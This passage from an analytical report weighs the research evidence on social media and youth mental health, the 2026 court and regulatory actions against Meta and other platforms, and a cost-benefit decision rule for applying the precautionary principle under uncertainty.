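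Subgroup results are easy to over-interpret, though. A researcher who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level can expect one false alarm even if the product does nothing. In the election study, the result for young women on Instagram came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the differences between the four age and sex groups narrowly missed significance. The result is a good reason to run a trial on girls, but it is weak proof by itself.

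Improvements among volunteers are even weaker evidence. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults could choose to give up social media for a week. HealthDay's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* reports that those with the worst depression improved most, and that a co-author called the variation between people "tremendous". But people at a low point when a study begins often improve anyway, and without a randomised comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the break.

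### Haidt and his critics

Haidt, a social psychologist, made his case to a wide audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed the book critically in *Nature*. Haidt's disagreement with Odgers and other sceptics concerns several separate claims.

Haidt begins with the decline in young people's mental health. Braghieri and colleagues cite a survey in which the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 reporting a recent major depressive episode rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Sceptics reply that doctors now screen more teenagers and record problems differently. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that such changes explained much of the rise in suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey. But changes in screening and recording cannot explain why more young people report symptoms in anonymous surveys, or why suicides among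 American girls rose. Haidt is probably right that mental health worsened, even if hospital records exaggerate the change.

Haidt then points to timing, because smartphones and social media spread among teenagers just as their mental health was getting worse. Odgers suggests other causes, including economic hardship and exposure to violence. Haidt replies that American problems cannot explain similar declines elsewhere. This part of his case is still weak, because many things changed in many countries over those years and a trend cannot show which of them mattered.

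The sceptics also argue that heavy users are often unhappy to begin with. Haidt's side cites the stronger associations for girls and cohort studies, and the Melbourne results support him here. But when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual observational methods to their own participants, the estimates differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. That should lower confidence in the surveys on both sides, including those that find almost no effect.

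In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and concluded that they did not show an effect, because the average of about 0.09 standard deviations was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and Rausch objected that he had included breaks of a week or less, when people may be in withdrawal. Their explanation is plausible, but choosing which studies to exclude after seeing the results is risky. Ferguson's average is almost the same as the college estimate that others cite as evidence of harm, so the two sides disagree more about the margin of error than about the size of the effect. The later election study, which has a narrow margin of error, suggests a small but real benefit for adults who leave Facebook.

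Haidt's boldest claim is that social media is a major cause of the decline. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, but only if its effect stayed constant for about 15 years. Allcott and colleagues found that Instagram's effect on people aged 18 to 24 was about 17% as large as that age group's decline since 2008, but they warn that this figure does not measure Instagram's share of the decline. Social media may have contributed substantially to the decline, but the evidence does not establish that it did.

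In 2026 Haidt and Rausch gave more prominence to what they call the "product safety question", whether social media is reasonably safe for children. This is a better question for a regulator. A product can harm children even while their mental health improves for other reasons, so the regulator does not have to explain the whole trend in mental health before acting.

### Two official reports from 2023

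In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, published an advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. He acknowledged that research was incomplete and that social media helps some young people, but concluded that nobody could yet say it was safe enough for children. He urged policymakers to set safety standards and enforce minimum ages, and parents to create times without phones. The advisory cited the college study and emphasized an observational study in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health. ECHO's *For Teens' Mental Health, Strong Friendships Matter More Than Social Media Use* describes a survey, also cited in the advisory, in which American pupils aged about 13 to 16 averaged 3.5 hours a day.

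That December, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Social Media and Adolescent Health*. It concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. It recommended design standards for the industry, better access to data, media education and more research, but did not recommend broad restrictions on young people's use.

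The two reports agreed on most of the facts. Both stated that social media benefits some adolescents and harms others, found gaps in the causal evidence, and called for companies to share more data. Their main factual disagreement was over how much observational studies can prove. The committee's caution was better justified, because a doubled risk among heavy users may partly reflect problems they already had.

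Murthy and the committee differed more over the burden of proof. Murthy asked whether anyone had shown that social media was safe, while the committee asked whether anyone had shown that it was harmful. If neither has been shown, the recommendation depends on which question is asked. In 2024 Murthy called for a warning label on social media, arguing that in an emergency one cannot wait for perfect information. Further studies of teenagers could not confirm or refute that argument, because it is about how much proof is needed before acting.

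Better studies could end the dispute over the burden of proof, which matters only while the evidence is insufficient, but people could still disagree about how much harm justifies a new policy. If trials proved that social media worsened teenagers' mental health by 0.06 standard deviations, Orben might still consider the effect too small to justify one, while someone else might think an extra ten seriously troubled teenagers in every thousand were too many.

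## What regulators and courts accepted as proof against social media companies

In 2026 juries, judges and regulators had to decide cases about social media while researchers still disagreed over how much it harms young people. Few had to settle that dispute. A jury in Los Angeles decided what had happened to one user, a jury in New Mexico decided whether Meta had misled teenagers, and European officials examined whether Meta had assessed its own risks properly. A company can lose on any of these questions without proof of how much harm social media does across a population.

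### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

Thousands of people have sued social media companies in California's state courts, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court oversees the cases together. The first to go to trial are bellwethers, test cases that help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. In the first, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M. claimed that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube.

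Jurors answered the causation question on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026): "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. To answer yes, the jurors had to find it more likely than not that Meta's negligence was such a factor.

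According to *Cyber Sip*, a podcast by the law firm Barclay Damon, Meta's lawyer argued that Kaley's problems had other causes, including a learning disability. This is a serious objection, but under the substantial-factor test, Meta was still liable if Instagram made existing problems worse. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Kuhl has since refused to exclude evidence of other causes, such as sexual assault, from a later trial. Such evidence can be painful for plaintiffs, but a company would struggle to contest causation without it.

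The plaintiffs needed experts to show that the platforms could cause such harm at all. The companies tried to exclude all 11 experts, but Kuhl admitted 10 (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). A California judge must keep out speculative expert opinions but may not choose between competing experts. Kuhl therefore decided only that the admitted experts' methods were reliable enough for a jury to hear their opinions. One of the experts, Kara Bagot, had concluded that features such as YouTube's autoplay could cause the kinds of harm Kaley described.

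Kaley testified that autoplay had contributed to her addiction and that infinite scroll had harmed her. Her testimony is good evidence of how she used the apps but weaker evidence of causation, since nobody can observe how their life would have gone without Instagram. Kuhl agreed with Google in a pre-trial ruling (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) that the causation issues were "undeniably complex", and left them to the jury.

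The jury had to decide a narrower question than most researchers study. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl therefore told jurors that they could hold a company liable only for harm from the platform's own design or operation, not for showing or recommending other people's content, according to AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*. Most experiments compare people who use a platform with people who leave it or use it less, so they cannot separate the effect of infinite scroll from that of the posts. To do so, researchers would need to compare the normal feed with one that stops after each page, much as Sharpe compared gambling machines with different maximum bets.

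Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led Kaley to content. Kuhl replied that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can be a cause of harm even if the content was also harmful. She also rejected Meta's argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim, because infinite scroll affects users regardless of what the posts contain. Her reasoning is persuasive for autoplay and infinite scroll but would be weaker for a recommendation system, since choosing which posts to show resembles an editor's work.

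The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70%, according to Pearl Cohen's *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (2026). It added $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that jurors reached the verdict on their ninth day of deliberations and split 10–2 on negligence and harm. California requires only nine of twelve votes in a civil case.

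A jury of twelve laypeople is poorly placed to resolve a question that divides specialists, and because juries don't give reasons, nobody can check which evidence persuaded them. But if courts dismissed every case until researchers agreed, the companies would win by default. Courts can at least make sure that jurors hear both sides. In separate federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts, which kept the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Those opinions may have been flawed, but a jury will get a misleading picture of the science if no expert defends a position that serious researchers hold.

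The Los Angeles verdict is compatible with a small average effect, because Kaley could belong to a badly affected minority. The verdict does not show how large that minority is. Kuhl denied the companies a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

### What internal documents can prove

The Los Angeles jurors saw internal messages, including one with the phrase "we're basically pushers". Such documents are good evidence of what a company's employees believed, and parts of the case depended on those beliefs. Whether Meta should have warned users depended on what it knew or should have known. For punitive damages, Kaley had to prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than for the rest of her claim. The jury found that she had proved this against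 both companies.

An employee's comparison of Instagram to a drug is weak evidence that Instagram causes depression, because the employee may have been summarising a careful study or making a joke. A regulator should look for any data behind the remark.

Some of Meta's data became public through New Mexico's lawsuit. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal presentation from August 2022, in which 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. About 7.4% used it late enough at night that most people would be losing sleep. These figures from Meta's own research into its users show how common the pattern was, but not what the same teenagers would have done without Instagram.

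A Meta presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app. This supports the claim that the design increases use, but showing that greater use makes teenagers ill requires other evidence. The presentation also described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain that limits impulses is still maturing, so Meta could hardly argue that it had never considered the risk.

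The documents are stronger evidence on sexual exploitation, because Meta had recorded its own system creating the danger. A June 2019 assessment reported that 26% of the accounts recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that a feature that suggested people to connect with was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

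Lawyers present the most damaging pages they can find, so a few quotations may not represent what a company's researchers generally concluded. Platforms test new features on randomly chosen users, and records of those tests could contain the comparison missing from the Los Angeles case. If a company had measured how removing autoplay affected teenagers' sleep or mood, the result would be far stronger evidence than any number of embarrassing messages.

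### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, and the court divided the case into two trials. The first concerned the state's law against unfair business practices. The jury had to count how many people under 18 had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

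75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

To reach this figure, the jury had to decide only whether Meta had misled young people and whether the truth would have changed their decision to use its product. It did not have to find that Instagram had made anyone ill.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second trial without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Typical examples are a polluted river or a foul-smelling business. This kind of claim suits diffuse harms because the state can rely on damage to a whole community without identifying which people the product injured. Meta objected that its platforms are private services, but the judge answered that their effects had spread to public schools, hospitals and the police.

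Meta also compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and treated psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, provided the main statistical evidence on mental health. He used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils and published studies to estimate that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. That figure is too low to win one teenager's lawsuit by itself, but the state could use it to show harm to a population.

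Ward's estimates deserve more doubt than the judge gave them. They rest partly on a one-off survey, and Ward could adjust only for the other causes the survey recorded. He also estimated that social media had caused a mental health concern in one in ten children aged 11 to 17, and that these children made up 21% of all those with such a concern. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the state's children in that age group had one (10/21), so the definition must have been broad. For comparison, the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges implies that Facebook caused about 7% of depression among students there, although today's platforms may do more damage.

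Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid rejected their approach as too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including what psychiatrists and teachers had seen. He was right that no single study has to be decisive. But he remarked that three of Meta's experts do not regularly treat patients, which has little bearing on whether social media harms mental health across a population.

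The judge also used official reports selectively. He quoted the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory at length on the dangers of design features. He cited the National Academies' report for the benefits of social media and for how many teenagers use each platform, but did not discuss its conclusion that research did not support a population-wide effect on adolescents' health.

He also argued, without relying on Ward's percentages, that features displaying popularity and encouraging use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss. This argument from a plausible mechanism is fairly strong for sleep loss, since time on an app at 2 a.m. directly replaces sleep, but weaker for depression, where researchers dispute the size of the effect.

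Meta pointed to poverty, abuse and other causes of mental illness in New Mexico, and to other platforms that teenagers use more. Biedscheid accepted these facts but held that Meta's conduct did not have to be the only cause. He relied partly on a 2017 California ruling that held makers of lead paint liable for a nuisance to which others had also contributed. The judges in the *Ethyl* case on leaded petrol had likewise refused to let a company escape responsibility because its product was one source among several.

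### The relief granted and refused

On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, in addition to the $375 million in penalties. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment and the rest is for prevention, screening, referrals and administration. The payment's legal purpose is to remedy the nuisance, though news reports called it a fine. The judge shortened the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the amount to reflect Meta's share of the market.

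| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 | |
| Design | No push notifications to under-18s at night or in school hours, with some exceptions; "like" counts hidden by default | Changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendation algorithms |
| Age | Better age estimation; proof of age from users who appear to be under 13 | Stricter checks, such as requiring young users to obtain identification |
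| Contact with adults | No messages from adults to whom a teenager is not connected; no recommending teenagers' accounts to such adults | A ban on end-to-end encryption on Facebook |
| Oversight | Public reports by Meta twice a year | An independent child safety monitor |

The 90-hour limit averages about three hours a day, so it would mainly affect very heavy users. It could help the minority most at risk, but it would barely change ordinary use and would not stop a teenager from moving to TikTok.

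Biedscheid found that infinite scroll and autoplay make the platforms very hard to stop using, yet he left both in place. He thought that making one company change them would hurt its ability to compete, and might violate the First Amendment and Section 230 because both features affect how content appears. Notifications and "like" counts are less closely tied to content, so he was willing to restrict them. In Los Angeles, Kuhl had allowed a jury to award damages partly because of infinite scroll. A company may therefore have to pay damages for the effects of a feature that another court will not order it to remove.

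Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed that the order left these features alone, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Her complaint is reasonable, but the judge had a good practical reason, since he had authority over only one company and one state. He wrote that rules for the whole industry should come from legislators or government agencies. Meta has said it will appeal, and the five-year period for its obligations pauses during an appeal if it posts a bond. Torrez expects appeals to last "months, if not years", Source NM reports.

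### Settlements without a finding

Another trial began in Oakland that month, in which four of the 29 states suing Meta in federal court were to present their claims first. It ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen child safety on its platforms, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports a maximum of $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. The agreement includes default time limits and other design changes for teenagers.

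The settlement does not prove whether Meta's products caused harm. A company certain that its product harmed nobody might still pay $18 billion to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $100 billion. The size of the payment reflects what Meta feared a court might do, along with the cost and publicity of more trials. Court approval would not change this, because a judge who approves a settlement does not decide whether the claims were true.

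A settlement can leave the public knowing less than a trial would, because witnesses never testify. But it can also bring design changes years before a final judgment would. Researchers could learn from the time limits if Meta introduced them in some states before others and shared the results, but a simultaneous change everywhere would be much harder to evaluate.

The second Los Angeles bellwether also ended without a verdict. Two plaintiffs had accused Meta and Snap of designing addictive platforms. *Meta settles another social media addiction case just before trial* (Bell, 2026) reported on 30 October that Meta had settled, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap then settled with both plaintiffs during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Kaley's case therefore remains the only Los Angeles bellwether in which a jury has ruled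 on causation.

### The EU's case against addictive design

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the serious risks that their design creates, including risks to mental well-being and to children, and to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. A platform can break this law by assessing a risk badly or doing too little about it, so the European Commission does not have to prove that Instagram made a particular teenager ill, or how many it made ill.

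In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had done both. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and that its screen-time warnings were too easy to dismiss. The changes it suggested included effective breaks and gradually disabling infinite scroll.

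In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook, saying their design encourages addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. After a preliminary finding, the company can examine the evidence and reply or offer changes. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to comply.

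This approach avoids much of the dispute over effect sizes. Meta cannot defend a poor assessment by pointing out that nobody has proved the harm, because the purpose of the assessment is to find out whether the harm exists. The duty to assess also falls on the party with the best data.

The dispute arises again when the Commission chooses a remedy. If a company's risk assessment is inadequate, the Commission can justify ordering a better one, but to order the company to disable infinite scroll, it needs some reason to think that this would help. If the company studies the feature properly and finds little effect, the Commission would have to show that the study was flawed or that the remaining risk was still too high. Otherwise officials could use the duty to assess risk to ban whichever features they already disliked. The Act also requires the company to consider freedom of expression when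 it reduces risks, and a pause in scrolling is easier to reconcile with that requirement than removing lawful posts.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's Parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent younger children from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents cannot waive the rule. Unlike the American courts, Parliament could impose the rule on all the major platforms together, so children could not simply move from Instagram to TikTok.

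A legislature does not have to meet a standard of proof. Communications minister Michelle Rowland told Parliament when she introduced the bill that almost two-thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen extremely harmful material online, including drug abuse, suicide or self-harm. That figure is evidence of exposure, but it does not show how much harm the exposure caused or that an age limit would reduce it, especially since children can still watch some content without an account.

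More than 140 academics and other experts had signed an open letter opposing a ban as too blunt. They had a point, because the ban also removes the benefits of social media for isolated teenagers, and no trial had tested such a policy. Supporters could reply that experiments on individuals cannot test it, since much of the hoped-for benefit depends on friends leaving together. Reddit and two teenagers challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it restricts political communication. This objection is stronger against a ban on accounts than against a rule about notifications, because the ban takes away one of the ways a 15-year-old can speak publicly.

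In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is almost two for every Australian aged 8 to 15, so the companies clearly acted. But the count does not show how many children opened new accounts with a false age, or whether anyone's sleep or mood improved.

The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that enforces the limit, set up an evaluation with outside academics to follow children and their parents over time. The law also requires an independent review within two years of the start date. One year is a short time to detect a change in mental health, particularly if friendships take longer to adjust. The limit began across Australia on the same day, so no region of the country can serve as a comparison. Evaluators could compare children just under 16 with those just over 16, but the older group will also have friends and younger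 siblings whom the law affects. Sleep and time online should change sooner than depression, and if evaluators found no change even in those, that would be strong evidence that the limit was not working.

The table compares what each decision-maker had to establish. The settlement with the states is absent because nobody had to establish anything.

| Decision-maker | Question | Standard of proof | Main evidence | Measure |
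|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March 2026 | Was negligent design, or a failure to warn, a substantial factor in harming one user? | More likely than not; "clear and convincing" for malice, oppression or fraud | Experts, the plaintiff's testimony and internal documents | $6 million in damages |
| New Mexico jury, March 2026 | Did Meta mislead young users, and how many did this affect? | More likely than not | Meta's statements compared with its internal knowledge | $375 million in penalties |
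| New Mexico judge, August 2026 | Did Meta contribute substantially to a public nuisance? | More likely than not; future harm had to be highly probable | Population estimates, internal documents, and testimony from doctors, schools and police | $567 million fund, a time limit and some design changes |
| European Commission, preliminary findings in February and July 2026 | Did TikTok and Meta fail to assess and reduce the risks of their design? | No fixed probability; EU courts can review the evidence | The companies' risk assessments, design features and signs of compulsive use | Possible fines and orders to change the design |
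| Australian Parliament, November 2024 | Should children under 16 have accounts? | None, within constitutional limits | Surveys of exposure to harmful content, and public concern | A minimum age, with fines for platforms |

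## Setting the level of proof by the cost of being wrong

The juries and judges in the social media cases applied long-established standards of proof. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", treats a mistake in either direction as equally bad, which suits a dispute over money between two parties. But a regulator's two possible mistakes, acting needlessly and failing to act when it should, are seldom equally harmful. A needless warning label does little damage, while a needless ban takes a useful product away from everyone who wanted it. A regulator can therefore reasonably demand less proof for a label than for a ban, and can estimate how much less with simple arithmetic.

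### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected harm is real, *L* the loss that a measure would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure, including whatever consumers lose. The regulator pays *C* whether or not the harm is real, but averts *L* only if it is. On average the measure therefore averts *p* × *L*, and it is worth adopting when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

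In the *Ethyl* case on leaded petrol, the D.C. Circuit weighed probability against severity in much the same way, but left out the cost of the measure. *L* is also narrower than severity because it includes only the harm that the measure would prevent, so even a severe harm does not justify a measure that would not reduce it.

Suppose a product may be causing losses of £1,000 million a year, and a regulator can require a label on it, limit its design or ban it. The table gives costs and losses in millions of pounds a year.

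| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the harm is real | Better than doing nothing | Best of all the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 5 | 50 | above *p* = 0.10 | from 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Design limit | 100 | 600 | above 0.17 | from 0.17 to 0.86 |
| Ban | 400 | 950 | above 0.42 | above 0.86 |

The last column comes from comparing the measures with each other. Moving from the limit to the ban averts another 350 but costs another 300, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 300/350, or 0.86. Moving from the label to the limit is worthwhile if *p* is above 95/550, or 0.17.

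A regulator who compares the ban only with doing nothing can easily miss a better option. At *p* = 0.6 the ban is worth 170 a year (0.6 × 950 − 400), but the limit is worth 260. Applying the civil standard would also lead to mistakes, because it would permit the ban at 0.6 and forbid the limit at 0.4, when the limit is still worth 140 a year.

The limit is a good option here because it averts most of the harm for a quarter of the ban's cost. Stake limits on gambling machines may work like this, but other products may have no such feature to restrict. If the limit averted only 200, it would never be the best option, and the ban would replace the label as the best option at 0.44.

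### Waiting for a study

Companies often ask regulators to wait for more research, and sometimes they have a good case. Suppose *p* is 0.4, the product will be on sale for another ten years, and a free study will settle after one year whether the harm is real. Leaving interest aside, a regulator who imposes the limit and keeps it for all ten years can expect to gain

10 × (0.4 × 600 − 100) = 1,400

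A regulator who waits a year will then ban the product if the study finds harm and leave it alone otherwise:

0.4 × 9 × (950 − 400) = 1,980

A regulator who imposes the limit for the first year and then follows the study gains

(0.4 × 600 − 100) + 1,980 = 2,120

Waiting for the study is better than a permanent limit because the study prevents expensive mistakes. There is a 60% chance that the product is harmless, in which case the regulator saves 100 a year for nine years by not restricting it. If the harm is real, which has a 40% chance, a ban is better than the limit by 50 a year over the same period. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains are 540 and 180, so a regulator who has already imposed the limit should be willing to pay up to 720 for the study, an amount economists call the value of information.

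But the companies' argument is a reason to do the study, not to leave the product unrestricted until it is finished. The limit adds 140 in the first year and doesn't make the study less useful. If the regulator can also lift the limit freely, the choice of measure for this year depends only on this year's probability. At *p* = 0.1, the limit would lose 40 in the first year, so the regulator should not impose it while waiting for the study.

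The limit combined with the study is a provisional measure, meaning a restriction with a fixed date or condition for reviewing it against new evidence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets governments adopt such measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but they must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Without that duty, a provisional limit could easily become permanent, which is the worst of the three options in the example.

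### When a provisional measure is a mistake

Some measures are hard to undo. If the regulator could tighten the limit into a ban but never lift it, imposing it now would be worth

0.4 × (500 + 9 × 550) − 0.6 × 10 × 100 = 1,580

which is less than the 1,980 from waiting. A limit that the regulator can lift may still require factories to buy new equipment. If that costs more than 140 and the equipment has no other use, waiting is again the better choice.

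Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes a classic argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about building on wilderness. A society can build on preserved land later but cannot restore wilderness it has built on, so preservation has extra value if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth. In 2000, Christian Gollier and colleagues extended this reasoning to harmful substances that accumulate. They showed that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter limits now, though only under certain assumptions about how people respond to risk. If one year's sales leave pollution that lasts for decades, the later damage belongs in that year's *L*.

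A measure can also prevent the study that would test it. A nationwide limit, for example, may leave researchers no comparison group. If the limit made the study impossible, the regulator would be left with the 1,400 from the permanent limit, and waiting a year would be better. If the limit only slowed the study, acting now would still be better as long as the result came within two years and nine months.

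The argument for waiting fails if the study never settles the question, because a regulator who waits without imposing the limit then gives up 140 every year. Waiting is better than even a permanent limit only if the answer arrives within about three and a half years. A regulator who agrees to wait should therefore announce a date on which the limit will take effect if the answer is still unclear.

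### Errors and values in science

The rule needs a probability, and regulators have to rely on scientists for most of the evidence behind it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot keep values out of such work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rudner thought people would rightly demand more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound.

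Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin had disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting doubtful cases as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real hazard.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, had replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This fits the rule well, since scientists would supply *p* and the regulator would decide how to value *L* and *C*. Douglas's example shows that the separation is incomplete, because *p* depends on how someone classified the doubtful slides. The separation is still worth aiming for. A regulator can ask the scientists to recalculate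 *p* with the doubtful cases classified the other way, and see whether it crosses a threshold.

In practice, most scientists do not report such probabilities. They test results at the 5% significance level, whatever a mistake would cost. Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for the mismatch between this fixed convention and the needs of policymakers. His own model uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be before someone acts on it. Let *p* now be the probability before a new study. The study's result must then be more likely if the harm is real than if it is not, by a factor of at least

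[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C* / (*L* − *C*)]

The second bracket compares the two mistakes. *C* is the cost of a needless measure, and *L* − *C* is the net benefit lost by failing to adopt a useful one. If *p* starts at 0.1, the factor is 9 × 100/500 = 1.8 for the design limit and 9 × 400/550 = 6.5 for the ban, each compared with doing nothing. A result three times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not would raise *p* to 25%, enough for the limit but not for the ban. Such a result can easily miss the 5% significance level, and a regulator who insisted on significance would then do nothing.

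In Kaivanto's model, a regulator should not wait for the next study when one mistake is so much worse than the other that no likely result would change the decision. When the two mistakes are closer in severity, he recommends waiting and monitoring. The range of cases in which waiting makes sense shrinks as studies become worse at distinguishing harmful products from harmless ones, because the decision then depends mostly on the severity of each mistake and the initial probability of harm. He expects people who distrust science altogether to follow their own views of how bad each mistake would be, and therefore to polarise.

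### Probabilities nobody can estimate

For a new product there may be no sound basis for saying that *p* is 0.4 rather than 0.2 or 0.7. This is a serious objection to the rule, but the regulator often does not need a precise figure. All three values fall in the range where the design limit is best, so experts who disagree that widely about the science could still agree on what to do.

If the plausible range crosses a threshold, or nobody can suggest a range, the regulator can compare the worst mistake possible under each option. The table shows how much the regulator would lose each year, in millions of pounds, compared with the best choice in hindsight.

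| Option | If the product is harmless | If the harm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 550 |
| Label | 5 | 505 |
| Design limit | 100 | 50 |
| Ban | 400 | 0 |

The worst possible mistake under the design limit is 100, the smallest of any option. But this method leaves out probability, so it would lead to the same limit for a harm that someone had made up. A regulator should use it only after finding enough evidence to take the harm seriously. Similarly, the EU courts do not allow restrictions based on purely hypothetical risks.

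The other numbers are also open to dispute. If the limit averts 300 instead of 600, it needs a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.17 to be better than doing nothing. *L* also puts illness and money in the same unit, which some people refuse to do. Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups will contest every input. That is a good reason to publish them, so that critics can see which disagreements would change the decision. A regulator who decides by intuition also makes these assumptions, but doesn't state them.

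### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

Some versions of the precautionary principle avoid the calculation by putting the whole burden of proof on the product's maker. Kaivanto quotes a particularly strict version from Brent Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Blackwelder told the US Senate in 2002 that when an activity risks significant damage and there is scientific uncertainty about it, the activity should be prevented "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this demands more certainty than a criminal conviction does.

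The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. Banning a pesticide may reduce harvests or push farmers towards a more harmful pesticide, and doing nothing leaves the original risk in place. If an unproved risk is enough to rule out an option, the principle rules out both the ban and inaction. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

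Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a precaution should be consistent with the principle used to justify it. The regulator decides how much evidence and how serious a harm should trigger action, then applies the same test to the side effects of the proposed measure. A ban fails if its side effects would also trigger action. Steel also wants regulators to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. The consistency requirement removes the contradiction as long as at least one option passes. If every option carries a serious and credible risk, the regulator still has to compare them.

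Kaivanto answers by counting any hazard that a measure creates as part of its cost. He defends only the weak form of the principle, which is limited to cost-effective measures. This works, but it means accepting much of Sunstein's point, because the regulator is now comparing costs and benefits under uncertainty. Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against versions like Blackwelder's but only slightly weakens the decision rule.

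Including such hazards can change the result. Suppose a ban would lead people to switch to a substitute that does £50 million of harm a year. The ban's cost rises from £400 million to £450 million a year, so even if the original harm is certain, the ban is worth only £500 million a year, the same as the design limit. If the substitute does any more harm than that, the ban is worse than the limit however likely the original harm is.

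### MTBE, the additive that replaced lead

From the late 1970s some refiners replaced lead with MTBE, a fairly cheap additive that also helped petrol burn more cleanly. As McGarity recounts in *MTBE*, a history of its regulation, the additive then leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks. It dissolves easily in water, and it spreads through groundwater faster and breaks down more slowly than the other main components of petrol.

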